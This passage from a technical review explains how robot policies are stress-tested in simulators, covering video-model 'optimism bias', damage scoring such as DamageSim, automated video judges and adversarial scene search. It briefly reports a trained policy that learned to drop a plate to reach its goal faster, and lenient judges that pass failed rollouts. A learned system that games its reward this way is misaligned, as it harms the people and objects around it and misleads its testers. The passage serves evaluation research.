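
They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and tested five of the policies. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials.

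For the policy that did best in ordinary conditions, the model predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more, and the new objects the most. The real trials supported this, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. This comparison keeps the policy fixed and varies the scene, as an adversary would, but it covers only four kinds of change. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7 percent of the time.

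The videos also suggested that the policy failed because it favored familiar objects. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana instead. The policies that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus similarly tended to fetch the soup whatever the instruction.

### Dangerous scenes

Video models can also test situations that would be dangerous to set up with a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards such as a knife or a person's hand, along with instructions for the robot. A language model kept a scene only if the danger depended on both the image and the instruction and the robot could misunderstand what to do. The researchers left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without a rollout.

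In one scene, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block. It reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid without removing them. The researchers set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues' trials, these trials re-created individual failures on hardware. But the study doesn't report how many scenes it generated, how many led to unsafe behaviour in simulation, or how many of those failures the real robot repeated. Its successful examples therefore can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate. The process was also not a full adversarial search, because one rollout's results did not influence the next scene.

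Both examples suit a video model well. The model only had to show the robot closing the laptop's lid with the scissors still in place so that a person could recognise the danger. It did not have to predict whether the screen would crack. Predicting whether a wet glass will slip is harder, because the outcome depends on the contact itself.

Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the video model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The rollouts were also too short for many household tasks, and human scoring would limit a large search.

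### Longer rollouts and automatic scoring

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, had already used a vision-language model to score simulated rollouts. Jeon and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained RoboWorld on the DROID dataset and started each rollout from the first images of a real RoboArena trial. Eight policies produced 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real RoboArena ratings.

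All this took about 100 hours on an H100 graphics card, or 86 seconds per rollout. At that rate, a search of 3,200 rollouts, the limit Zhao and colleagues set, would take about 76 hours.

The scoring method contributed to the high correlation. RoboWorld gives a policy 5 points for success, 4 for coming close, and 2 for approaching the object without touching it. If the video breaks down when the robot touches the object, the policy still gets 3 points for reaching it. When Jeon and colleagues counted only successes and failures, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922.

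Partial credit makes the comparison between policies fairer, but it can't show whether a grasp would have held. This matters because most of the breakdowns happened during contact, when objects fell apart or changed shape. The automatic judge, GPT-4o, was also too lenient. In about 100 rollouts that people checked, its scores were roughly one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes marked a rollout as successful when nothing in the scene had moved.

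Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines, operating rooms and other unusual places. About half of the edited images passed a manual check. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ratings, which came from the original, ordinary scenes. The new surroundings therefore barely changed the simulated ranking, but we can't tell from this how the policies would rank in a real mine.

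*Interactive World Simulator* compared simulated and real results for four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, moving a mug and sweeping up a pile. Each task had 20 starting arrangements, which were the same in simulation and reality. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly in all four tasks, but in every task except pushing the block, the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation. The starting arrangements resembled the training data, while an adversary would look for ones that did not.

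### Grasps that never happened

The high correlations can hide a serious error, in which the simulated gripper picks up an object that the real one misses. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by replaying real robots' recorded movements in video models. Any difference in the outcome then comes from the model, not from the policy choosing different movements.

The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and closing or opening drawers. Each recording lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts, roughly 40 percent of which failed. A vision-language model checked each predicted outcome against facts from the real recording, such as whether the gripper held the cup. A second score measured how closely the predicted paths of the arm and objects matched the real ones. The table gives scores out of 100 for five models on one type of robot.

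| Video model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full recording | Path, first 30 s | Path, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

All five models got worse over longer recordings. They also predicted the arm's motion much better than the object's. In the shorter test, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's path and 45.4 for the object's. This helps explain why a video model can correctly show a robot reaching for a hand but incorrectly show it lifting a piece of fruit. Liquids are not necessarily harder for a video model than small solid objects. Picking fruit was the weakest task for several models, while pouring water went fairly well, perhaps because a cup is larger and easier to locate.

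The outcome scores count errors in both directions, so they don't show how often a model turned a failure into a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) gives a clearer picture of that bias. It compares video models with the physics simulator RoboTwin on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. For the baseline model, the best-fitting line was:

predicted success rate = 0.919 × success rate in RoboTwin + 0.087

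A policy that never succeeded would get a predicted success rate of 8.7 percent, while one that succeeded 90 percent of the time would get 91.4 percent. The bias was therefore largest where the policy was weakest, mainly because the model showed completed tasks after failed grasps. *DreamTrue* then trained the model further to follow the robot's actions more closely. The average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and the overall bias almost disappeared.

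A video model can also show a policy failing at the wrong step of a task. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran policies in seven video models and compared the results with those from RoboTwin. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size in RoboTwin, it failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of attempts and while placing a block in 16 percent. In the video model DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the policy's placing when its main problem was grasping.

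### Why models invent successes

People usually record demonstrations to teach robots a task, so most of the recordings show successes. A video model trained on them learns that when a gripper closes around an object, the object usually rises with it.

The images and movements may contain too little information to overcome this expectation. If a 128-pixel image covers 64 centimetres of table, each pixel covers 5 millimetres, which can be the difference between a good grasp and a miss. Suppose the gripper appears slightly off-centre, and that this is five times as common in missed grasps as in successful ones. If 95 percent of the grasps in the training data succeeded, the probability of success is:

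0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 5) = 0.79

The model would still show a lift about four times out of five. If only 60 percent of the training grasps had succeeded, it would show a lift 23 percent of the time given the same evidence.

*MiraBench* (2026) calls this tendency "optimism bias". In one example, the text described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video generator Wan2.2 showed the robot lifting it cleanly.

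Adding failed attempts to the training data should help, but it may not be enough. About 20 percent of the attempts in the WorldOracle training data for the robot in the table were failures or poorly executed, and the models still made many errors. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, which presents the model dWorldEval, attributes part of the problem to model design. Many video models treat the robot's actions as secondary information, so they can predict what usually happens in similar images instead of the result of those actions. The paper describes such models as "self-correcting" failures into successes. dWorldEval gives actions a more central role.

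*GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses a benchmark, WMBench, that pairs real rollouts with simulated ones. It finds that, for evaluating policies, a video model's ability to follow the robot's commands and stay consistent over a long rollout matters more than how realistic its images look for a few seconds.

### What an adversary misses

Suppose a real robot fails to grasp a certain mug in half of its attempts, and the video model turns 80 percent of those failures into successes. The simulated failure rate is then 10 percent. The simulated robot would have a 66 percent chance of succeeding in all of four attempts, compared with 6 percent for the real robot. The adversary would probably move on to other scenes.

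If another mug is easy for the real robot but falls apart in 20 percent of the simulated videos, and the scorer counts these as failures, the adversary will select that mug. It will then report a false alarm and miss the real weakness. A video model can therefore overestimate the robot's success in some scenes and underestimate it in others. This may be why simulated success rates were too low in the Veo study but slightly too high in most tasks in *Interactive World Simulator*.

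Zhang and colleagues tested whether seven video models can predict when a small change to a scene makes a policy fail. In RoboTwin, they found 60 pairs of similar scenes that differed only in an object's position, angle or size, but in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. Across the models, 95.2 percent of the predicted differences in success rate were too small.

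In one pair, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. In those four models, an adversary would have turned the bottle back towards the angle at which the policy always succeeded.

The test covers only pairs with a large real difference. A model that ignored every change would understate all of these differences, so the 95.2 percent figure shows that the models react too weakly to changes, but not that they always favour success. The test also doesn't measure how often the models predict a sharp drop where none exists, which would produce false alarms.

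A tester can check for invented successes without new robot trials. Developers often have recordings of real failures, and the tester can replay the same movements in the video model, as Duan and colleagues did. If 20 of 50 failed grasps appear as successes, the estimated rate of invented successes among such failures is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 26 to 55 percent. The rate could be higher in edited scenes, because they are less like the training data.

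This check can also help testers choose a simulator for each kind of failure. A video model may be good enough for finding scenes in which the robot chooses the wrong object or reaches towards a person, even if it fails to show many missed grasps. For failures that depend on weight, friction or a few millimetres of alignment, a physics engine with measured values is better because the tester can at least vary those values and see whether the result changes.

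## Deciding what counts as a failure

In any simulator, someone has to decide whether the robot failed. The usual rule checks only whether the task is complete, so it misses any damage the robot does. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), Balaji, Bahety and colleagues found that NVIDIA's VLA GR00T opened a simulated microwave in 92 percent of rollouts, but did so without damaging anything in only 4 percent.

A robot can also finish a task after hitting someone's hand or taking an object nobody asked for, like the orange that went into the bin with the plastic bottles. An adversary that searches for task failures gets no reward for such rollouts and moves on to other scenes. To find these rollouts, the tester needs a failure criterion for each kind of harm.

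### Rules with a margin

A formal safety rule names a quantity, a limit and the times at which the limit applies. For example, a gripper must always stay at least 10 centimetres from a person's hand. If d(t) is the distance in centimetres at time t, the robustness value of a rollout is:

ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − 10 over the whole rollout

If the gripper's closest approach is 14 centimetres, the value is +4 and the robot has kept the rule; if it is 7 centimetres, the value is −3 and the robot has broken it.

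Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. *STeP* (2026) uses it to monitor robots while they work, and describes it as covering spatial, temporal and logical conditions on continuously varying quantities. The value of an "always" rule is the smallest margin over time, as above, and the value of an "eventually" rule is the largest. If a robot must obey two rules, the combined value is the smaller of their two values. A rule against disturbing other objects can be scored the same way. If nothing except the target may move more than 2 centimetres, the value is 2 minus the largest distance, in centimetres, that any other object moved.

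An adversary can use a graded value to see which edits bring the robot closer to breaking a rule. Suppose it tries three positions for the hand, and the gripper's closest approaches are 30, 22 and 14 centimetres. All three rollouts pass, so a pass-or-fail score would be the same for each. The robustness values are +20, +12 and +4, which suggests moving the hand further in the same direction. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, cites work that similarly uses temporal-logic rules as training rewards.

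The value remains useful after the first failure. If simulated distances can be wrong by up to 2 centimetres, a result of −1 centimetre might be a pass on the real robot, but −3 centimetres would still be a failure. An adversary that keeps searching for lower values is therefore less likely to return false alarms than one that stops at the first failure.

The smallest margin doesn't show how long a violation lasted, so a gripper that stays 7 centimetres from a hand for ten seconds gets the same score as one that comes that close for an instant. Combining rules also requires a common scale, which dividing each margin by its limit provides. With limits of 10 centimetres and 20 newtons, margins of 4 centimetres and 2 newtons become 0.4 and 0.1, so the force is closer to its limit.

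Finally, the value depends on how often the software measures the distance. If it measures 20 times a second, a gripper moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres between measurements. If the gripper moves towards the hand and straight back between two measurements, the recorded closest approach can be 2.5 centimetres too large. Measuring at every physics step almost removes this error.

### Turning force, heat and liquid into damage

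OopsieVerse gives the robot and every object a health score that starts at 100. At each physics step, its DamageSim software subtracts points for harmful contact, temperature and liquid. If an object has several parts, its health is that of the most damaged part.

For contact, DamageSim splits each force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration, which is large in impacts, and a component at right angles to it, which is meant to capture squeezing and pressing. It adds up each kind over all contacts, giving F∥ and F⊥, and then calculates:

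load = α F∥ + β F⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, E is the load it can bear, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health above that load. The appendix to *OopsieVerse* lists the values. A wineglass can bear 15 newtons and loses 100 points of health for each newton above that, so a load of 16 newtons destroys it in one step. A plate can bear 50 newtons and loses 10 points per newton above that. A box of crackers can bear 200 newtons and loses 1 point per newton above that.

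Heat and liquid also cause damage only above a threshold. The robot loses one health point per step for each degree above 40. A laptop can have 20 simulated droplets touching it without damage, and loses 5 points per step for each additional droplet.

DamageSim runs in both OmniGibson, which is built on NVIDIA's Omniverse platform, and RoboCasa, which uses MuJoCo. Only OmniGibson simulates the temperatures and liquids needed for the second and third kinds of damage. Balaji and colleagues built 17 tasks in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, based on 21 designs. For example, the robot has to shelve a cereal box among fragile objects, pour water near a laptop, add a log to a burning fire or lift an egg. Most tasks have a shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage.

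The researchers tested GR00T, without further training, on eight tasks. "Safe" here means that the robot completed the task with no damage at all.

| Task | Simulator | Completed, % | Completed safely, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | OmniGibson | 8 | 4 |
| Open a microwave door | OmniGibson | 92 | 4 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | OmniGibson | 28 | 8 |
| Ignite wood | OmniGibson | 60 | 0 |
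| Open a single door | RoboCasa | 92 | 32 |
| Turn on a microwave | RoboCasa | 92 | 12 |
| Move food from counter to microwave | RoboCasa | 20 | 20 |
| Turn on a stove | RoboCasa | 88 | 8 |

On average, GR00T completed 60 percent of rollouts, and 11 percent safely. The paper reports 30 rollouts per task, but all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests there were 25. On the four RoboCasa tasks, π0 completed 17.5 percent of rollouts, and none safely.

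The definition of "safe" is strict, since even a slight overload of the robot's own arm counts as damage. This strictness explains only part of the gap, because average health in the microwave-door rollouts was 34 out of 100. The safe-completion measure also leaves out harm in failed attempts. When GR00T moved food to the microwave, every completed rollout was safe, but average health over all rollouts was 29.

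Another experiment shows how an optimiser exploits a criterion that leaves out damage. Balaji and colleagues trained a policy to put a plate on a counter, rewarding it only for reaching the target. It learned to drop the plate, which was quicker, and almost never finished safely. When the training also penalised damage, the policy finished safely more than 80 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested two policies on a real Franka arm, in 20 trials each. The first was trained only on demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health scores. It behaved unsafely in 75 percent of trials, for example by toppling a bottle or spilling water on a laptop. The second was trained on demonstrations recorded with and without the scores on display, excluding any in which simulated health had fallen below 95. It behaved unsafely in 15 percent of trials. The simulated score therefore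 separates careful from careless behaviour well enough to be useful in training. But the user sets the load at which a simulated wineglass breaks by hand, and the experiment can't show whether a real one breaks at the same load, because people judged the real trials by looking for visible harm.

### Precautions in the right order

Checking only the final scene can miss some hazards. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene contains an apple on a clean plate. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches each safety condition to a risky action and requires the condition to be met either just before the action or afterwards. For example, the agent must wipe the plate before placing the apple on it, and must turn the stove off after using it.

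IS-Bench has 161 household scenarios in OmniGibson with 388 safety risks. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before the risky step, and the rest require one after it. The agents are vision-language models that choose from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or placing an object, so the benchmark tests their decisions rather than their grip or movement.

The researchers tested 16 models with only a general reminder to consider hazards. The table shows three of them. The last two columns give the share of required precautions the agent took, counting a precaution only if the risky action it applies to came up.

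| Model | Tasks completed, % | Completed safely, % | Precautions before, % | Precautions after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 82.4 |

These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show what a check of the final scene would miss. The agents usually turned things off after using them but rarely dealt with a hazard before acting. This may be because an agent has to spot such a hazard in the camera images, whereas it can work out from its list of past actions that the stove is still on.

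Asking the models to list the risks before planning raised the share of precautions taken by 9.3 percentage points on average but lowered task completion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o completed only 53.8 percent of tasks with this prompt, and its rate of safe completion did not change. When the prompt stated the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o completed 67.5 percent of tasks safely, so it could follow most of them but often failed to recognise when they applied.

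An agent can also score well on precautions by doing very little. When the conditions were stated, one version of Qwen2.5-VL took 100 percent of the required precautions beforehand but completed only 1.8 percent of the tasks, probably because it never reached most of the risky actions.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks the robot's actual movements against timing rules. The rules require, for example, that a released object come to rest and that a robot that has touched raw food be cleaned before it touches clean dishes. The study tested seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, though not every policy on both. On the kitchen tasks, each policy tested broke at least one rule in 29 to 42 percent of rollouts, including some in which it completed the task.

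To compare policies fairly, Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. On LIBERO, the policies that completed more tasks also broke fewer rules per opportunity. In the kitchens, the policies that completed more tasks showed a slight tendency to break more, but with five policies this could easily be chance.

Timing rules of this kind give only a yes or no at each moment, so they have no natural robustness value. An adversary can still use the number of violations or how long they last as a rough score.

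### Perception, planning and execution

A single safety score can make an incompetent robot look careful. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scoring perception, planning and execution separately in the household simulator AI2-THOR. The perception score is the share of relevant objects that the agent identifies. The planning scores are how often it refuses the instruction and how often it produces a complete plan. The execution score is how often the simulator carries out the plan.

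When given harmless instructions, the model GLM-4V produced a valid plan 92 percent of the time, but only 4.7 percent of instructions led to successful execution. This gap between planning and execution matters more with dangerous instructions. When told to harm a person, the model Qwen2.5 refused 46 percent of the time and produced a plan 53 percent of the time, but the simulator carried out only 0.2 percent of the instructions. Some plans fail because the simulator doesn't support an action that a real robot might be able to perform, so a tester who looked only at execution could wrongly conclude that the agent was almost perfectly safe.

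Separate scores can also help an adversary choose what to edit next. If the agent overlooks the hand, changing the lighting or viewpoint may reveal more failures. If it sees the hand and reaches anyway, changing the instructions may reveal more.

### Programs that check the wrong condition

Every criterion so far depends on software that can itself be wrong, as when EmbodiedStudio's scoring programs rejected successful attempts.

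A rule that reads well in English can still give wrong results when coded. Huang and colleagues began with the rule that a grasp must remain stable until the robot releases the object. Coded literally, this rule fails a robot that is still holding the object correctly when the recording ends, because there was no release. It also passes a robot that lets the object slip, because the software counts the slip as a release. Simulated contact can also disappear for a single frame, which looks like a release. Huang and colleagues split the rule into two and added exceptions for these cases. In total, they turned ten readable rules into 20 programs.

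A program can also check less than the condition it stands for requires. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the safety conditions. One requires that no electrical appliance be nearby when the agent pours tea, but the program checks only that a power strip is not next to the mug. That may be enough in the original scene, but if an adversary put a toaster beside the mug, the robot would still pass. Human annotators confirmed that a safe plan satisfies the conditions in each task, but this can't show that every unsafe plan violates them.

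### Judges that misread the video

When the condition can't be written as a program, testers often have a vision-language model judge the video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully inserted.

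The judges did better when they could determine the outcome from which object had moved. In one failed attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the judge's written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues read a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, and noticed that the judges tended to mark attempts as successful when the video was unclear. They did not count how often this happened. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 percentage points.

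Automated judges can reject successful runs or pass failed ones. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 real robot videos, recognising 90 percent of the failures but only 66 percent of the successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the video judge in RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs. The survey also describes a judge that passed 26.1 percent of failures on a task with a can. Better instructions reduced this to zero on the same videos, but the judge then recognised only 68.8 percent of successes.

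A judge that mistakes successes for failures can fill a search's results with false alarms. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 scenes, and the judge has the error rates from *OSCAR*. It will flag 45 of the failures and 323 of the 950 successes, so only 12 percent of the reported failures will be real, even before counting simulator errors. A judge that instead passes most failures will return fewer false alarms but hide most of the scenes the adversary is looking for.

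Training a judge for the task can help a lot on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on 268 new attempts by the robot model used in training. On videos from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the trained judge scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 89 percent of the time, about the same as before training (90 percent).

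A program can read object positions directly from a physics simulator, so there is little reason to use a video judge to check whether a cup is on a shelf. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) reports that even on accurate videos from a simulator, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the simulator's own success rule only 81.6 percent of the time.

### Thresholds on unreliable forces

Reading forces directly from the simulator has its own problems, because a physics engine may compute an object's path well but the force at any one step badly. Suppose a robot sets down a 0.2 kg wineglass at 0.1 metres per second, and the engine stops it within one step of 2 milliseconds. The force needed to stop it is:

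0.2 kg × 0.1 m/s ÷ 0.002 s = 10 N

Adding the glass's weight gives 12 newtons, below the limit of 15 in OopsieVerse. Halving the step to 1 millisecond doubles the stopping force and brings the total to 22 newtons, so DamageSim would destroy the glass even though the robot did the same thing. Soft contact reduces this effect by spreading the impact over several steps, but then the peak force depends on how soft someone chose to make the contact.

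Averaging the force over a fixed period helps, because the average over 20 milliseconds is about 3 newtons with either step length. The tester would then need a new limit for the average, preferably based on measurements of real glasses.

Under sustained pressure, DamageSim's formula subtracts points at every time step without accounting for the step's length, so halving the step would double the damage from the same squeeze. Multiplying the damage by the step length and rescaling Λ would correct this.

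False contacts can also trigger a threshold. A force-based criterion would probably record severe damage to the can that PhysX ejected from its basket, and an adversary searching for the lowest health score would keep returning to that basket.

### Checking the scorer

An adversary exploits scoring errors just as it exploits simulator errors, so the worst apparent failures it finds are the first place to look for scoring errors.

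1. Write down in plain words what counts as a failure, including borderline cases such as a brief touch.
2. Run a short trial search and watch the 20 rollouts with the worst scores. If a scoring error explains any of them, correct the rule and restart the search, because the wrong scores also influenced which scenes came next.
3. Draw 50 rollouts at random from those that the scorer passed and 50 from those that it failed, covering every kind of edit.
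4. Have a person label them without seeing the scorer's verdict, with the option of "cannot tell".
5. Count the wrongly passed rollouts, the wrongly failed ones and the unresolved ones separately.
6. After any correction, repeat the count on new rollouts.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial tasks, likewise recommends reporting all three numbers for visual judges. A judge can reduce its errors by skipping difficult cases, so a low error rate means little without the share of cases it answered.

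A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be useless if most of the attempts in its test set are failures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the judges in FailBench, has a published accuracy of 80.6 percent on a test set in which 79.7 percent of the attempts were failures. On the 60 attempts from the same source, half of them successes, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

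Failures wrongly marked as passes are easy to neglect because a search produces so many passes. If a person checks 50 of 3,000 passes and finds that 2 are failures, the estimated error rate is 4 percent, or about 120 missed failures in total. Even if the person finds none, the true rate could be as high as 7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Huang and colleagues had a person review all 81 violations that their software found in human demonstrations, and the person agreed with every one. They checked only 19 cases in which the software had found no violation. The software was correct in all 19, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 18 percent. The check also relied mostly on careful human demonstrations, whereas an adversary would produce stranger movements.

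They also varied seven thresholds one at a time. Six had no effect on the verdicts. The seventh was how long a forbidden contact may last before it counts as a violation. Agreement with the human labels was perfect up to the chosen setting of one second and fell to 75 percent at two seconds. One second may be reasonable for a gripper that brushes against a counter, but a blow to a person's hand is over much sooner, so a rule about people would need a shorter limit.

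## Searching for conditions that make the robot fail

Once a failure criterion can score any rollout, an adversary can search for the scenes with the worst scores. Testing each scene takes at least one rollout, so the search method affects how many failures the adversary finds in a given number of rollouts and how different those failures are.

### The search problem

Let θ be the list of values that the adversary can change in a scene, such as a bottle's mass and position, and let Θ be the set of plausible values. J(θ) is the policy's score in that scene, which can be its success rate or its average robustness value. The adversary looks for the plausible scene with the lowest score:

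θ* = argmin J(θ), for θ in Θ

Nobody can calculate J(θ) directly, so the adversary has to estimate it by running the policy. Four rollouts of a scene can only give a success rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Zhao and colleagues allow 3,200 rollouts, enough to test 800 scenes four times each. Their scenes have 25 adjustable values, and a grid with only two settings for each would contain about 34 million scenes.

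The adversary also has no gradient, the calculation of how the score changes when each value changes slightly, which engineers use to train neural networks. A pass-or-fail result gives no slope to follow, because moving a cup by a millimetre usually leaves the result unchanged and occasionally reverses it. A robustness value often varies more smoothly, but the adversary would still have to measure the slope by experiment. With 25 values, a single step would take 26 scenes, one with the original values and one for each changed value.

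A single worst scene is rarely enough for a developer to repair a policy, because the repair requires failures with different causes. If a search only minimises J(θ), its objective doesn't reward finding a second cause after the first.

### Random and evenly spread scenes

The simplest method is to draw scenes at random. If the policy fails in a share p of them, the chance that N scenes include at least one failure is:

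1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a robot fails in 1 percent of scenes, testing it in 300 random scenes gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails in 0.01 percent, the tester needs about 30,000 scenes for the same chance. Random sampling is therefore good enough for common failures but too slow for rare ones. It does worst when a failure requires an unusual combination of scene properties. If three properties each have to lie in a particular fifth of their range, one scene in 125 qualifies. With eight such properties, one in about 390,000 does.

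Random draws also leave gaps by chance. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a company's account of its own testing product, avoids them with Latin hypercube sampling, which for 10,000 scenes divides each property's range into 10,000 slices and uses each slice once. Kim tested a scripted pick-and-place program this way, varying eight properties, including friction, mass, object size and the number of obstacles. A Franka arm running the program succeeded in 33.3 percent of the scenes.

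A second stage drew 10,000 more scenes from the parts of each range where the arm had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. The arm succeeded in these scenes 63.9 percent of the time. This stage found fewer failures than the first because its purpose was to map the border between success and failure. The whole study, including 10,000 rollouts with a second robot, took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

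This method finds the border one property at a time, averaging over the others, so it can be imprecise when the border depends on a combination of properties. Kim partly compensates by manually assigning 30 percent of the second-stage scenes to heavy, slippery objects. The simulation ran at only 60 physics steps per second, compared with 500 in LIBERO, so a tester would need to check results near the friction limit with a shorter time step.

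### FATE-VLA, step by step

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, use earlier results to predict where the next failure will be. They tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, π0, GR00T N1.6 and EO-1) in the simulator SIMPLER on one task, picking up an object. Each scene contained one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, in a particular position and orientation. Each search had 200 rollouts, and they repeated it ten times.

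One version of the method works as follows.

1. Generate several random candidate scenes and run the one that is farthest from every scene tested so far. Repeat until there is at least one success and one failure.
2. Train a random forest on the results. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 150 of them, whose combined output estimates the probability of failure in a scene. A cheap model that stands in for expensive trials in this way is called a surrogate.
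3. Generate new candidates, some near earlier failures and some elsewhere.
4. For each candidate, get the predicted probability of failure from the forest. Then measure the distance to the nearest tested scene and rescale it to between 0 and 1, which gives the candidate's novelty.
5. Combine the two numbers into a score, and run the candidate with the highest score.
6. Add the result to the data, retrain the forest, and go back to step 3.

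The score is a weighted sum:

score = α × predicted failure + (1 − α) × novelty

The weight α is the smaller of 0.85 and i/N, where i is the number of the current test and N is the total. Early in the search, novelty counts for more. Suppose that the adversary has to choose between two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted failure | Novelty | Score at α = 0.6 | Score at α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
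| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

In a search of 200 tests, α reaches 0.6 at test 120, and the adversary picks B, which is less likely than A to make the robot fail but is more novel. The two candidates tie at test 140. From test 170 on, the adversary picks A, and α stays capped at 0.85 so that novelty always has some influence on the choice.

A second version sorts the candidates by novelty instead of using weights, and runs the first one that the surrogate classifies as a failure. If there is none, it runs the most novel candidate. The table gives the median percentage of tests in which the policy failed. "Spread out" means the adversary used only the distance rule from step 1.

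| Policy | Random | Spread out | Weighted score | Sorted by novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 |

GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 64.4 percent of the random scenes and in 34.7 percent of those that the sorting version chose. The policy, the task and the seven objects were the same, and only the sampling of scenes changed, so GR00T would still succeed about 64 percent of the time on new random scenes. The search found about 131 failures from 200 rollouts, compared with about 71 from random sampling.

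Spreading the scenes out raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all the gain came from the surrogate. This may be partly because failures were common. A policy that fails in a third of random scenes has weaknesses almost everywhere. A search for rare failures could depend more on covering the whole space of scenes.

The sorting version found more failures, but for a smaller share of the objects. With GR00T, it found failures for 84.8 percent of the objects on average, compared with 95.7 percent for random sampling and 97.1 percent for the weighted score. However, its failures covered slightly more of the table than those from random sampling.

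Kanwal and colleagues ran no hardware trials. In *A Practical Recipe*, SIMPLER's ranking of policies under layout changes agreed only weakly with their ranking on real robots, so it is uncertain how many of these failures would occur on a real robot.

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) chooses test scenes without the initial rollouts that a surrogate needs, much as Majumdar and colleagues predicted failures from edited images. It generates random scenes and uses activity inside the policy's network to measure how far each one is from the policy's training data. It then keeps the most distant scenes, drops near-duplicates, and tests the policy in the rest. The policies failed in 92.33 percent of these tests.

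That number means little by itself, since OpenVLA failed in 95.3 percent of random scenes in Kanwal and colleagues' study. Distance from the training data also doesn't distinguish a useful test from an absurd one, and measuring it requires access to that data, which developers do not always release.

### Improving a whole population of scenes

A surrogate model can learn from 200 results when a scene has only a few properties, but with 25 properties, the same number of results covers the possible scenes much more sparsely. Population search needs no predictive model. It runs a group of scenes, keeps or favours the ones with the most failures, and varies those to make the next group.

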